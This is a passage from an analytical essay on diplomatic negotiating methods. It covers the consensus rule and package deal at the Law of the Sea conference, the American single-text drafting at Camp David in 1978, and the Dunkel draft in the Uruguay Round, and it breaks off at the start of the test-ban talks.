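The new procedure was slow. The conference had hoped to finish a revised text in May 1978, but the first revision came out a year later. Some of that delay would have happened anyway, since the groups were working on the issues nobody had solved. The rule also made it harder for the leaders to surprise anyone. After 1978 the United States objected to many provisions, but it could no longer complain that a single chair had slipped them in.

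Amerasinghe died in December 1980, and Koh succeeded him as president. In August 1981 the conference made the text its official draft, six years after the chairs wrote the first version. The Collegium issued a final list of changes in 1982, shortly before the conference adopted the convention by a vote.

### Koh and the seabed mining model

Koh's group had to decide how much a mining company should pay the Authority. Nobody had yet mined the deep seabed commercially, so nobody knew what mining would cost or earn. Engo had left the figures out of the 1977 text because they rested on assumptions that delegations had not accepted. Some delegates in Koh's group thought it was pointless to discuss detailed terms, and pointed out that the Alaska pipeline and North Sea oil had cost far more than forecast. The others persuaded them to try, and Koh set up a group of financial experts.

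The experts disagreed about the form of payment as well as the amount. The Soviet Union and several other countries wanted a production charge, a fixed percentage of the value of the metals. With this charge, the Authority would receive money as soon as production began and would not need to check a company's accounts, but the company would have to pay even if it was losing money. The United States, Japan and the European Community wanted a smaller charge combined with a share of profits, so that payments would partly depend on how well the company did.

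The experts needed common figures to compare these proposals. They agreed that a cost model from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) was the best study available. In the model, a mine would cost $559 million to develop and $100 million a year to operate, and would bring in $258 million a year. It would therefore earn $158 million a year after operating costs, enough to repay its development costs in about three and a half years, ignoring interest, tax and payments to the Authority.

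Delegates could then see how much each assumption affected the results. For instance, the model used an average metal content of 2.8% for the nodules, while some delegates cited newer studies that put it at about 2.4%. With the same prices and operating costs, the lower figure would reduce a mine's income by about a seventh but its earnings after operating costs by almost a quarter. A production charge would fall only in proportion to income, so it would take a larger share of those earnings. This helps explain why countries with mining companies wanted payments to depend on profits.

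Koh proposed that each company pick the system that suited its country's economy, so the delegations did not have to choose one for all. By September 1978, according to Oxman, his profit-sharing option started low and rose over time, with the increases delayed if a company had not recovered its initial costs. Such terms can appeal to both sides when their forecasts differ, because a government that expects large profits will value a share of them highly, while a company that fears losses expects to give up little by promising it. Braeuninger and Koenig (2000) noted that James Sebenius, the former US delegate, considered such differences in forecasts and attitudes to risk in his own study of the financial terms.

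Koh reported that all the delegations considered the model a very good study, though some questioned its assumptions. They relied on it because it came from a university rather than a government at the table, and because they could challenge one number without throwing out the rest. Sebenius (1982) argued more generally in *The computer as mediator* that a model can help negotiators if they find it independent and credible. It gives them a neutral way to test proposals and lets them be "convinced" by the analysis without "conceding" to an opponent. A single text can help for much the same reason.

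Sebenius also warned that models may be irrelevant when negotiators' basic values clash, as they did over a proposed annual "charge to mine". The Soviet delegation argued that a state should not have to pay for the right to mine the seabed, because mankind owned the seabed and the state was part of mankind. Cost estimates could not resolve this objection. Koh renamed the payment an "annual fixed fee" and let companies deduct it from their costs.

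The production charge was easier to settle by bargaining over numbers. Koh calculated what the Soviet and Norwegian proposals would raise from one mine over 20 years, rounding its annual income to $260 million. The last row applies his method to the rates in the 1982 convention.

| Terms | Production charge | Total over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet proposal | 7.5% throughout | $390 million |
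| Norwegian proposal | 8% for 5 years, then 16% | $728 million |
| 1982 convention | 5% for 10 years, then 12% | $442 million |

The final charge was lower than in either proposal during the early years, when companies would still be recovering their costs, and the total it would raise was much closer to the Soviet figure. No one can know whether delegates would have reached similar terms without the model. Delegates also never found out how accurate the model was, because the 1994 agreement on seabed mining dropped these rates before anyone had paid them.

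## Did the package deal and consensus rule help the Law of the Sea Convention?

The conference tried for more than eight years to avoid a vote, but adopted the convention by one in 1982. The consensus rule and the package deal probably helped states agree on most of the law of the sea. But the package also tied those rules to a mining system that several rich countries rejected. The convention entered into force only in 1994, after governments rewrote the mining part.

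### A vote in reserve

In November 1973 the UN General Assembly approved what diplomats called the gentleman's agreement. Under it, the conference should make every effort to reach consensus on matters of substance, and vote on them only after exhausting those efforts. The agreement included no test for deciding when those efforts had been exhausted.

Governments disagreed about how much weight to give consensus. In the debate that December, recorded in the United Nations' *13th plenary meeting* (1973), the US delegate called voting a last resort. Kenya's delegate replied that nobody should expect unanimity on every point, and Jamaica's wanted it made clear that the conference could vote where necessary. This fits the argument in Lockwood Payton's *Consensus Procedures in International Organizations* (2010) that states ask for consensus when they expect to lose votes, however powerful they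 are.

The delegates hadn't agreed on their rules of procedure either. Amerasinghe proposed a deadline of 27 June 1974, after which the conference would vote on the rules if necessary. He predicted that this would push delegates towards consensus, and they did adopt the rules by consensus in Caracas.

According to an anniversary article from the United Nations (2014), the conference could vote on the text only after deciding that it had exhausted all efforts at agreement. That decision required two thirds of those voting, including a majority of the states at that session. The president could defer a vote while he looked for a compromise. If all 157 states at the final working session had taken part, 105 could have forced a vote and 53 could have prevented one.

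The option to vote can matter even if nobody uses it. Suppose a government values a draft treaty at 38 points and having no treaty at 42. If any objection can block the treaty, the government objects. But if the others can adopt the treaty anyway, objecting may leave the government outside a treaty that its rivals have joined, which might be worth only 35. The government then does better to accept the draft. Lockwood Payton calls this bargaining in "the shadow of the vote". Melissa Blue Sky, an environmental lawyer, made a similar point about UN climate talks when she told Sentient Media that consensus works only because of the threat of a vote.

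The majority also has a reason not to outvote the minority. Koh said in the United Nations' *185th Plenary meeting* (1982) that states which vote against a proposal naturally don't feel bound by it. A law of the sea without the main navies and fishing fleets would be worth little. US diplomats thought developing countries had made concessions only because of Koh's influence and his warnings that the industrialised states might leave, according to the State Department's *Telegram From the Mission to the United Nations*, a confidential cable from December 1982 about paying for the treaty's next stage.

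The consensus rule therefore worked best while both sides had something to lose from a vote. A government that expected to do well enough outside the treaty had little reason to fear one.

### What did each side get?

The 1958 conference produced four separate conventions, and states could join whichever they liked. Jamaica's prime minister, Edward Seaga, said at the signing of the 1982 convention that this had defeated any claim that the rules were universal. Neither the 1958 conference nor the next one, in 1960, agreed on the width of the territorial sea, the belt of water that a coastal state controls almost as fully as its land.

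This time governments treated the oceans as one subject. Seaga called the result a package of "numerous mini-packages". The table lists the main ones, with a rough judgement of who gained and who made concessions.

| Subject | What states agreed | Who gained | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Territorial sea | Up to 12 nautical miles | Coastal states that wanted more than the traditional 3 | Naval powers, and states that had claimed more than 12 |
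| Straits | Ships and aircraft may pass through without permission | Naval and shipping powers | States beside the straits |
| Economic zone | Coastal states control resources out to 200 miles | States with long coasts | Countries that fished far from home |
| Continental shelf beyond 200 miles | Coastal states keep the resources but share some revenue | States with broad shelves | The same states, through the shared revenue |
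| Deep seabed | An international Authority controls mining, by companies and by its own Enterprise | Developing countries | Countries with mining companies |
| Disputes | Most disputes can go to a binding decision | States too weak to enforce their rights alone | States that preferred to stay out of court |

The first two rows depend on each other. If countries on both sides of a strait claim 12 miles, any strait less than 24 miles wide becomes territorial sea. Under the ordinary rules there, submarines have to surface and foreign aircraft have no right to fly over. The United States and the Soviet Union would hardly have accepted 12 miles on those terms, so they got a new right, transit passage, which lets submarines stay submerged and aircraft fly over. States beside the straits had to accept this, but they also got the wider territorial sea.

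Some countries accepted losses on one subject in return for gains on another. Landlocked states lost the freedom to fish in waters that became their neighbours' economic zones, but they got a right to some of the fish there and a share in the benefits of seabed mining. Poor countries with short coasts and no navies had little to gain from transit passage, so the mining system was one of the main attractions of the package for them.

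Separate groups had negotiated the parts of the package, but late in the talks delegates could hardly change one part without upsetting the rest. A statement of 7 April 1982 records Koh's warning that amending one part could have drastic consequences for the whole (United Nations, 1982).

### Why ban reservations?

When a state joins a treaty, it can often attach a reservation, which exempts it from a particular provision. Reservations would have undone the package deal by letting states keep their gains without making the concessions they had agreed to in return. A naval power could have accepted transit passage and opted out of the mining rules, while a state beside a strait could have accepted the economic zone and opted out of transit passage.

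Article 309, in the United Nations' *Final Provisions*, therefore bans reservations except where another article expressly allows them. States may still declare how they read the convention, but these declarations can't change the convention's legal effect on them. The package also allows some flexibility. For example, a state may exclude disputes over military activities from binding settlement.

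The ban applies only to states that join, so a state that stays out can still claim that a rule has become customary international law, meaning law that binds states because they generally follow it and accept it as law. Koh tried to counter such claims at the closing ceremony. According to the United Nations' *193rd Plenary meeting* (1982), he said that the convention contained a lot of new law and did not merely write down old customs. His example was the continental shelf. The broad-shelf states had won a larger shelf by agreeing to share revenue, so in his view a state outside the convention could not claim it.

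### How the package broke

Delegates expected to finish the treaty in spring 1981, according to Multinational Monitor's *Law of the Sea* (1981). But Ronald Reagan had become US president that January, and on 2 March his officials decided to prevent the talks from concluding until they had reviewed the whole draft. James Malone, the new head of the US delegation, described the change to the secretary of state in *Briefing Memorandum From the Special Representative of the President*, reporting that eight people had lost their places on the delegation, including its previous head, George Aldrich.

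According to *Why Did the United States Reject the Convention?*, the conference held two sessions that year but did no serious negotiating because the United States refused to discuss substance. The other states could have tried to adopt the treaty without the United States but chose to wait, which suggests they badly wanted it to join.

In January 1982 Reagan announced that the United States would return to the talks. He called most of the draft acceptable but demanded changes to the part on mining (Reagan Library, 1982). He wanted assured access for mining companies and a larger say for the states that would pay most of the costs. He also objected to forcing companies to transfer their technology and to letting national liberation movements share in the benefits.

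Reagan also objected to the amendment procedure. Under Article 316, changes to the mining rules would bind every party a year after three quarters of them had ratified. The United States could therefore have been bound by amendments that the Senate had never approved.

Koh and his colleagues spent April looking for a compromise. The conference received 30 formal amendments, and Koh deferred the votes on them for eight days (United Nations, 1982). He then asked the sponsors not to press for votes, because adopting a divisive amendment might destroy the chance of consensus. Several sponsors agreed.

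On the morning of 30 April, the Group of 77 offered to accept the latest compromises, including some that went further than it liked, if the conference adopted the treaty by consensus. Koh then read out a letter from the head of the US delegation asking for a recorded vote. Canada's delegate recommended a compromise that a group of 11 countries had proposed earlier. In the United Nations' *181st Plenary meeting* (1982), Koh said he wished the United States and others had been more receptive to it a few weeks before.

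The conference adopted the convention that day by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. The Intergovernmental Oceanographic Commission's *Report on the Participation by the IOC Representative in the Eleventh Session* (1982) lists the states that did not vote in favour. The United States, Israel, Turkey and Venezuela voted no. The Soviet Union and most of its allies abstained, as did the United Kingdom, West Germany, Italy and several other western European countries. France and Japan voted yes, although both had an interest in seabed mining.

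Some governments opposed the convention for reasons other than mining. Israel objected to the standing the convention gave the Palestine Liberation Organization, according to JTA's *Israel and the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea*, and Turkey disliked provisions on maritime territory. Opposition builds up this way when governments can't join only part of a package, because a government with one serious objection has to reject everything.

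In July Reagan announced that the United States would not sign. He pointed out that the states voting no or abstaining produced more than 60% of the world's economic output. In his statement (Reagan Library, 1982), he praised the rules on navigation and conceded that seabed mining wasn't yet commercially worthwhile. The United States was therefore giving up a treaty it mostly liked because of seabed mining.

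Koh blamed ideology, telling the Multinational Monitor (1982) that conservatives who thought the United States could look after its interests without the UN had won the argument in Washington. The same magazine reported that the convention guaranteed mining rights to six consortia, several of which included US companies. Still, Reagan's objections were specific, and other industrialised countries shared some of them.

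The United States also had a good alternative to agreement, which was to treat the navigation rules as customary law and refuse the mining rules. In June 1980 Congress had passed a law that let US companies get mining licences. One section of it, now in the U.S. Code as *Declaration of Congressional intent* (2017), anticipated a separate seabed treaty if the conference failed to adopt one. The threat of a vote was weak because the United States expected to keep most of what it wanted even if it lost.

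### The 1994 agreement

The convention opened for signature in December 1982, and 119 states and other entities signed on the first day. The United States, the United Kingdom and West Germany did not sign. Koh hoped for the necessary 60 ratifications within two years, but they took almost eleven. The convention entered into force a year after the sixtieth, on 16 November 1994.

Governments began moving towards new mining terms in 1989. They couldn't easily amend the convention, because amendments to the mining part had to go through the Authority, which wouldn't exist until the convention was in force. Instead, they wrote a separate agreement, which the General Assembly adopted in July 1994. It overrides the mining part wherever the two conflict, and any state that has joined the convention since then has also had to accept the agreement.

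Braeuninger and Koenig describe the agreement as a major concession to the industrialised countries, which won looser limits on production and more weight in the Authority's decisions. The agreement also removed compulsory technology transfer and reserved a seat on the Authority's council for the United States if it joined. Wolfrum (1995) judged the changes to decision-making necessary to broaden support for the mining system, and also linked them to the changed political climate since 1982.

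The agreement brought in many of the countries that had stayed out. Germany joined in 1994 and the United Kingdom in 1997, and by November 2014 the convention had 166 parties, including the European Union.

Even with the agreement, the United States has not joined the convention. President Bill Clinton signed the agreement and sent it to the Senate with the convention in 1994, but the Senate has never voted on either. Opponents continued to argue that the changes had not gone far enough, and Groves argued in *Why Reagan Would Still Reject the Law of the Sea Treaty* (2007) that Reagan would have turned down the revised treaty too. According to Koh's *Peace at Sea* (2016), the United States nevertheless treats the convention as customary law and expects other countries to do the same. This doesn't extend to the mining system. In April 2025 President Donald Trump ordered officials to speed up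 permits for mining the international seabed under the 1980 US law, bypassing the Authority.

### Was the package worth it?

The favourable view is that the package produced rules that even states outside the convention follow. The United Nations article argues that states generally judge each other's conduct by the convention, whether or not they have joined it. It adds that no state has formally proposed reopening particular provisions. The UN has an interest in praising its own conference, and the second claim is hard to reconcile with the 1994 agreement. But Reagan's praise for the navigation rules is good evidence, since he had no reason to overstate the merits of a treaty he was rejecting.

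Critics can reply that the package delayed widely accepted rules because of a dispute about mining. If governments had put the mining system in a separate treaty, the rest might have entered into force in the 1980s with the United States as a party. The 1994 agreement gives this argument some support, because governments rewrote the mining part without undoing the other bargains.

But by then governments had had twelve years to get used to the other bargains. It is much less clear that they could have split the package in 1975 or 1982. The UN had started the process in 1967 because of a proposal about the seabed, and developing countries had enough votes to block a treaty that left the seabed out. They would have had little reason to give the naval powers transit passage in one treaty while waiting for a mining system in another.

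The delay also did less harm than its length suggests, because states were already following many of the rules and seabed mining was not profitable. But custom could not create institutions. The convention's tribunal, its binding procedures for disputes and the Authority could not begin before 1994, and a country outside the convention still has no vote in the Authority.

Writing before the final vote, Buzan noted that a conference could produce a convention that then failed in practice, or produce none and still achieve a lot if states used its drafts as a guide for their own laws. The Law of the Sea conference had elements of both, since its mining system failed in its original form while its rules on zones and navigation spread before they were binding.

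The consensus rule appears to have helped the convention more than the package deal did. If the conference had voted from the start, developing countries could probably have passed a mining system even further from what the industrialised states wanted, and more of those states might have stayed out. Under a strict consensus rule, the United States could have blocked the entire convention in 1982. Because the rules allowed a vote when consensus failed, the conference could still adopt the text, but the United States did not join.

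The package was less fair to developing countries than it looked in 1982. They had accepted transit passage and other navigation rights partly in return for a strong seabed mining system. But the United States could claim the navigation rights under customary law without joining, and in 1994 the industrialised countries got the mining system weakened. The ban on reservations stopped parties from accepting the provisions they wanted and rejecting the rest, but it did not stop a powerful state outside the convention from doing so.

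## What did the single text contribute at Camp David?

At Camp David the drafter, Jimmy Carter, was the president of a superpower, and there were only two parties. Between 5 and 17 September 1978, he got Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, and Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, to sign two agreements. One set terms for a peace treaty and the return of Sinai, the Egyptian desert that Israel had occupied in the 1967 war. The other was a plan for the West Bank and Gaza, Palestinian territories also occupied in that war. The single text probably helped with both agreements, but the first led to a treaty about six months later and the second mostly failed.

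### Two bad days without a draft

Carter did not plan to start with an American text. According to the journalist Lawrence Wright in The Cairo Review's *Lessons from the Thirteen Days in September* (2019), he saw himself as a facilitator who would help two quarrelling men understand each other. On the first day, Carter told Sadat that he would hold back any American proposals until the two leaders had explored their differences, according to his diary, which is quoted in the State Department Office of the Historian's summit chronology, *Draft Summary of Meetings*.

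The talks therefore began with a rival draft. On 6 September Sadat gave Begin a paper containing Egypt's maximum demands. Begin thought it read like a victor's terms for a defeated enemy, and the next day he disputed dozens of its points. Carter called the discussions "very, very bitter", and Sadat said he saw no reason to continue. Two American ambassadors, Hermann Eilts and Samuel Lewis, had warned Carter not to bring the leaders together so early. Eilts recalled in *Camp David Negotiations* (Eilts, Lewis and colleagues, 1994) that Sadat and Begin rarely spoke to each other after that.

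Sadat had also privately given Carter a list of concessions he was willing to make and trusted him to decide how to use it, according to the introduction to the Center for Israel Education's *Memorandum of Israeli Delegation Consultation with US Secretary of State Cyrus Vance* (2018). Begin gave Carter much less of this kind of information. Carter later wrote that Sadat seemed to trust him too much and Begin not enough, as quoted in the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*.

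### The first American drafts

On 8 September Carter told both leaders that the Americans would write a proposal. Harold Saunders, an assistant secretary of state, drafted it the next day. His version, published as *Draft Text Prepared by the Assistant Secretary of State*, covered Sinai, the West Bank and Gaza in 15 numbered paragraphs. The Israelis received a revised version on the afternoon of 10 September and argued over it with Carter from 9:30 that night until 3 in the morning.

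Sadat saw the text only on 11 September, after the Americans had changed it in response to Israeli comments. That evening an Egyptian diplomat, Ahmed Maher, told Eilts that the Egyptians regarded the text as a "U.S.-Israeli paper". Eilts replied that the Americans had rejected many of Israel's suggestions. Maher accepted this but said his delegation would have found the text much easier to accept if it had also seen the first version. Eilts recorded the exchange in that day's *Memorandum of Conversation* (Office of the Historian).

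The drafts suggest that Maher had a point. Saunders's version included several provisions from Egypt's own paper, such as references to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Both were gone from the 10 September version, available from ibiblio as *A Framework for Peace in the Middle East Agreed at Camp David* (1978). That version still let the International Court of Justice settle disputes and mentioned the pre-1967 borders. By the time the Egyptians got their copy, the Americans had removed the court's role, and the Egyptian foreign minister, Mohamed Kamel, complained that he could find no mention of the old borders. His colleague Osama el-Baz was surprised that the Americans had used so little of the Egyptian paper, according to the Office of the Historian's record of their meeting on 12 September. He evidently didn't know that Saunders's version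 had used more of it.

Carter also used the text to bargain. Saunders had allowed "agreed modifications" to the old borders, and the next version allowed only "agreed minor modifications". According to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Camp David Negotiations*, Carter added "minor" to have something to trade away. A neutral drafter following the one-text procedure would not do this.

In other ways the Americans stayed close to the procedure. Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state, kept asking Kamel where the text fell short and promised to study Egypt's suggestions without promising to accept them. But he also invited the Egyptians to submit new wording. On 13 September Carter, el-Baz and Aharon Barak, Israel's attorney general, spent nearly eleven hours redrafting the plan. By then Egyptian and Israeli officials were negotiating directly again, but over a shared draft and without their leaders.

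The summit almost failed despite the single text. On 14 September Carter asked Moshe Dayan, Israel's foreign minister, how best to end the deadlocked talks. Dayan suggested a paper that set out the two sides' differences next to each other, paragraph by paragraph, which would have turned the single text into a compilation. The next morning Sadat told Vance he was going home. Carter persuaded him to stay until Sunday, but also had an adviser prepare a speech announcing failure.

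### Did it take 23 drafts?

Fisher and Ury wrote in *Getting to Yes* that the Americans produced some 23 drafts in 13 days, a figure often repeated since. In The Cairo Review's *Reflections on Camp David at 40*, William Quandt, who worked on the Middle East for Carter's National Security Council, remembered "some twenty versions" of the broader plan. The Sinai agreement went through several more drafts. The figure of 23 is therefore plausible, but the Americans wrote their first draft on the fifth day, so they had nine days for drafting rather than 13.

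The exact number of drafts depends on what counts as one. Lewis kept a file of successive versions, many with handwritten notes, and Carter's papers contain several undated ones. The two sides also didn't see every version, as Maher's complaint shows.

The number of versions is also a poor measure of how much the drafting achieved. Most were drafts of the plan for the West Bank and Gaza, which mostly failed, whereas the Sinai agreement started as notes Carter made in about half an hour.

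### Carter's draft on Sinai

Carter wrote those notes on a yellow pad on 12 September, after studying his maps. He took them to Sadat, who asked for only two changes in a 15-minute meeting. The typed version, Carter's *Draft Framework for a Settlement in Sinai*, allowed Egypt to keep one division within about 50 kilometres of the Suez Canal, and allowed only UN forces and lightly armed police in a strip along the Israeli border. Israel would make its first withdrawal three to nine months after the treaty. Carter also wrote Egyptian place names above the Israeli names for the airfields.

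The draft was much vaguer about the Israeli settlements in Sinai. It mentioned the withdrawal of Israeli "personnel" without making clear whether this included settlers. Carter had also crossed out a statement, which appears in the Jewish Virtual Library's copy of the draft, that there were no preconditions for treaty talks. Sadat insisted that there were preconditions, and one was that the settlers leave. Begin told Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, that he would lose his right eye and his right hand before he agreed to dismantle a single settlement.

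They solved this outside the text. Begin agreed to let the Knesset, Israel's parliament, decide in a free vote. Letters published by Indiana University Press state Egypt's position that there would be no treaty talks unless the Knesset voted to withdraw the settlers. This arrangement let Sadat keep his principle without requiring Begin to give up the settlements on his own authority. The Knesset approved the withdrawal later that month.

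The Americans also had to abandon the package deal because Begin refused to accept one document covering both Sinai and the Palestinian territories. Carter persuaded Sadat to split it into two, each of which could take effect even if the other failed. Eilts recalled that the Egyptian delegation tried hard to link them again, because otherwise Egypt could get Sinai back while the Palestinians got nothing. The delegation did not succeed, and Kamel resigned.

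### How the settlement freeze fell apart

The Americans wanted Israel to stop building settlements in the West Bank and Gaza while negotiations over those territories continued. The table shows how the settlement clause changed.

| Version | What Israel would stop | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| First American draft, 9 September | New settlements and expansion of existing ones | During the negotiations |
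| Draft of 10 September | Left blank | Left blank |
| Last American draft, 16 September | New settlements and expansion, unless the parties agreed otherwise | From signing and during the negotiations |
| Carter's formula, late on 16 September | New settlements only | The same |
| Begin's letter, 17 September | New settlements only | During talks on the peace treaty with Egypt |

The Americans left the blank on purpose. Vance told Kamel that the United States hoped to resolve other matters with Israel first and assured him that the final document would cover settlements. This postponed one of the hardest clauses until the last night.

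Carter and Begin came away from that night with different accounts. Carter wrote in *Note Prepared by President Carter* that they had agreed on the exact words and decided to move them into a public letter from Begin. Barak's minutes, which the historian Kenneth Stein (2023) introduces, record Begin calling a freeze unacceptable and speaking only of three months. When Carter read out his formula, Begin said he would think it over.

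Barak's minutes are probably more reliable on this point, because he based them on notes he took at the meeting, though he edited them afterwards and worked for Begin. Vance also told Quandt as the meeting broke up that the length of the freeze was still unclear. But Carter wrote that he read his version to Barak the next day and Barak did not dispute it. Quandt concluded that nobody will ever know exactly what happened.

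Moving the clause to a letter made it easier to misunderstand. In the section on the West Bank and Gaza, "the negotiations" clearly meant the talks about those territories, as Carter argued in the Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in Israel*. In a separate letter, Begin could tie the freeze to the treaty talks with Egypt, which were supposed to take three months. Stein writes that Carter believed Begin had promised five years, but Carter's message to Begin expressly denied this.

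Carter rejected Begin's letter on the last day and asked for another. But a dispute over Jerusalem was threatening the summit, and Carter told Sadat about the freeze as though Begin had agreed to it. After the signing, Begin sent the same letter again. Later that month, Lewis told Begin that Sadat had relied on Carter's belief when he signed. Begin replied that he would promise only three months, even if the treaty talks took six, according to the Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Embassy in Israel to the Department of State*. Quandt thought the episode made the Americans look "weak and incompetent".

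The Americans got into trouble when they took a clause out of the text and let the leaders sign without it. Keeping to the one-text procedure might have prevented this, since each side would have had to accept or reject the same complete text.

### Words that meant two things

Participants at a later reunion agreed that they had used "constructive ambiguity", meaning wording vague enough for each side to accept on its own terms. The Center for Israel Education's account of the reunion gives the example of "modalities", which stood for future arrangements that nobody could yet define. Quandt called the language of the broader plan "virtually incomprehensible".

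One important example concerned UN Security Council Resolution 242, which called on Israel to withdraw from territory it had occupied in 1967 in return for peace. The draft of 10 September quoted the resolution's phrase about the "inadmissibility of the acquisition of territory by war", to which Begin objected. The signed text, the United Nations' *Framework for Peace in the Middle East* (1978), omits the phrase but accepts the resolution "in all its parts". Egypt could point out that these parts included the phrase, while Israel could answer, as it already had, that the phrase was in the preamble and so wasn't binding.

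Sadat and Begin could not agree on even vague wording about Jerusalem, so each wrote a letter. Sadat treated Arab Jerusalem as part of the West Bank, while Begin called the whole city Israel's indivisible capital (both letters are in the United Nations' *President Sadat to President Carter*). In another letter, published by The American Presidency Project, Carter acknowledged that Begin would read "West Bank" as "Judea and Samaria", the biblical names Begin used for the territory.

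Vague wording was useful because Sadat needed something about the Palestinians to show other Arab governments, and Begin would not have signed a clear promise to withdraw. But vague wording works badly when somebody has to act on it. Two governments can disagree for years about the meaning of "modalities", but whether Israel builds a settlement is a yes-or-no decision.

### The people who weren't there

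No Palestinian took part in the summit. The United States had promised Israel not to deal with the Palestine Liberation Organization, and American law also restricted contact. Jordan was absent too, although the plan called for it to help set up Palestinian self-government.

Egypt argued for Palestinian interests, but it had its own reasons to settle. Saunders wrote in his first draft that a final treaty should provide for "an expression of consent to its terms by the people concerned", but the next day's version left this out. The signed text restored a form of consent, a vote by elected representatives of the territories, but only on an agreement that others would have negotiated with them.

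Kamel had warned Vance that the text would frighten off Jordan and Saudi Arabia, and Jordan never joined the talks. Stein (2010) notes that Palestinian self-rule did not begin until after the Oslo Accords of 1993. Quandt now thinks the Americans should have settled for a peace between Egypt and Israel, with a general commitment to a wider peace in the preamble. That would have avoided giving other Arab leaders roles in a plan without consulting them.

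More drafts could not have fixed this. A drafter can respond only to the complaints of people who get to see the text.

### What else explains the agreement?

Stein gives much of the credit to American diplomats who had spent months narrowing the differences before the summit. *Personal Note Prepared by President Carter*, written before the others arrived, supports this. It already listed Resolution 242 as the basis for talks, a ban on new settlements, and five years in which the West Bank's sovereignty would remain undecided. The later drafts changed the wording of the broader plan more than its design.

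Sadat also had a worse alternative to a deal than Begin did. He had angered much of the Arab world by visiting Jerusalem in 1977 and could hardly go home with nothing, while Begin could go home still holding Sinai. This fits the result, in which Sadat recovered Egypt's land but gave up most of what he had wanted for the Palestinians. On 16 September, Carter made failure look even worse for Sadat by listing everything he would lose.

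American promises mattered as well. Strieff (2013), in *The President and the Peacemaker*, argued that neither country was likely to make peace without economic, military and political guarantees from the United States. On 15 September, for instance, American officials discussed Israel's airfields with its ministers and repeated that they were ready to supply equipment. Egypt wanted the Americans involved too. According to the Office of the Historian's *Constructing Frameworks for Peace*, Brzezinski heard that Sadat had refused a proposal from Israel's defence minister, Ezer Weizman, for a deal without them.

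Strieff thought Carter's personal involvement made American promises more believable but weakened his leverage over both leaders, because he had staked so much on the summit that he could not easily walk away. This may be one reason he let the signing go ahead without a proper letter on settlements.

*"Getting Control" at Camp David*, a set of notes on Strieff's research, lists three things Carter did to make the summit succeed. He kept the press out, insisted on a single text, and separated the issues between Egypt and Israel from the Palestinian question. With the press out, neither leader had to defend each concession at home before he knew what he would get for it.

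The best evidence for the single text comes from comparing the two halves of the summit. The talks nearly collapsed within two days when they were based on Sadat's paper, but the same delegations kept working for another week once they had an American text. American aid and the absence of the press don't explain the difference, because neither changed during the summit. But Carter began keeping the leaders apart at almost the same time as he introduced the text, so the comparison can't show which change mattered more. The text probably kept the talks from collapsing, while American power and Sadat's need for a deal did more to determine the terms.

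In July 2000 President Bill Clinton tried to mediate at Camp David between the Israeli prime minister Ehud Barak and the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat. The Americans presented a text early on but withdrew it when the parties objected, and the summit ended without an agreement. In 1978 Carter's team had kept revising its text after both sides complained. A lack of persistence does not fully explain the different result, because Clinton's summit had to deal with Jerusalem, refugees and final borders, all of which Carter's had postponed.

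### Why a conference couldn't copy Camp David

Carter needed the consent of only two people. When the Egyptian delegation objected, Sadat could overrule it, and Eilts thought the agreement was possible only because Sadat trusted Carter enough to overrule his own delegation. At a conference, a chair who wins over one head of delegation still has to persuade more than a hundred others, most of whom need approval from their governments.

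The order in which governments see a draft is also harder to manage at a large conference. At Camp David, showing it to Israel first offended only the Egyptian delegation, and Carter could spend hours with Sadat repairing the damage. A conference chair who consults anyone privately leaves dozens of governments wondering what the others have changed. The chair also usually has no aircraft or aid to offer them.

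Above all, the Americans made agreement easier by leaving out parties who would probably have rejected the text. A conference working by consensus can't do that. If Jordan and the Palestinians had been at Camp David with the power to block the plan for the West Bank, Begin and Sadat might have signed only the Sinai agreement.

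## Why have some chairs' texts been adopted and others rejected?

Carter could leave some governments out of the Camp David talks, but a conference chair has to satisfy governments like them. Since the Law of the Sea talks, governments have adopted chairs' texts on trade, nuclear testing and climate change, but not on plastics. The adopted texts mostly built on work that delegations recognised as their own, and the most powerful states could accept them. Even a text like that can fail if every government has a veto. Supporters of two arms treaties got past vetoes by taking the treaties to the UN General Assembly, which could adopt them by vote.

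### The Dunkel draft

The Uruguay Round, which began in 1986, was a negotiation among more than a hundred governments over world trade rules. It took place under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), whose members decided by consensus. Ministers met in Brussels in December 1990 to finish the round, but their draft left them a great many decisions. Officials called it a "first approximation" of the results, but Raghavan (1990), in *Draft Final Act*, thought it contained too many alternatives and gaps to fit that description. The meeting broke down, mainly over farm subsidies.

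Arthur Dunkel, GATT's director-general, also chaired the talks among officials. During 1991, negotiating groups worked on each subject, and where they couldn't agree, Dunkel and the groups' chairs wrote compromises themselves. On 20 December he issued a complete 441-page draft. *The Optimists and Pessimists on the Uruguay Round* (Raghavan, 1992) reports that Dunkel called it a "single package" but avoided saying that governments had to take it or leave it.

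Dunkel then adjourned the talks so that governments could study the draft over the holidays. When they returned on 13 January, their reactions were mixed and muted, but they all agreed to keep going and aim for a deal by mid-April (Raghavan, *One More Final Sprint to Success or Failure*, 1992). Dunkel proposed four tracks for the remaining work. One was a legal clean-up, which a drafting group had begun by early February (SUNS, *Work Begins on "Cleaning Up" Draft Final Act*, 1992). Another allowed governments to seek changes at specific points in the text.

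Governments missed the April deadline and several others. According to SUNS (1993), the United States turned against the draft's plan for a new trade organisation in December 1992, although it had taken part in the consultations that produced the plan. Governments concluded the round in December 1993. They had changed some of the farm provisions after a separate deal between the United States and the European Community, but kept the trade organisation and renamed it the World Trade Organization.

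A GATT tribute to Dunkel, available from the WTO, suggested that his draft might turn out to be the defining moment of the round. That seems about right, though tributes are usually generous. Ministers had only a few days to assemble a deal from the Brussels draft, whereas Dunkel's draft was a deal that would stand unless they agreed on something better. However, his draft could not have settled the farm dispute without the Community and the United States, and the Community's 1992 reform of its farm policy also made a settlement easier.

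### Ramaker's test-ban treaty

In 1994 the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating body in Geneva that works by consensus, began drafting a ban on all nuclear test explosions, using a rolling text that compiled the parties' proposals. By January 1996 the text had 1,200 brackets around disputed language, ideas and punctuation, according to the Acronym Institute's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997). The General Assembly had asked for a finished treaty by that autumn, and the compilation wasn't going to produce one.

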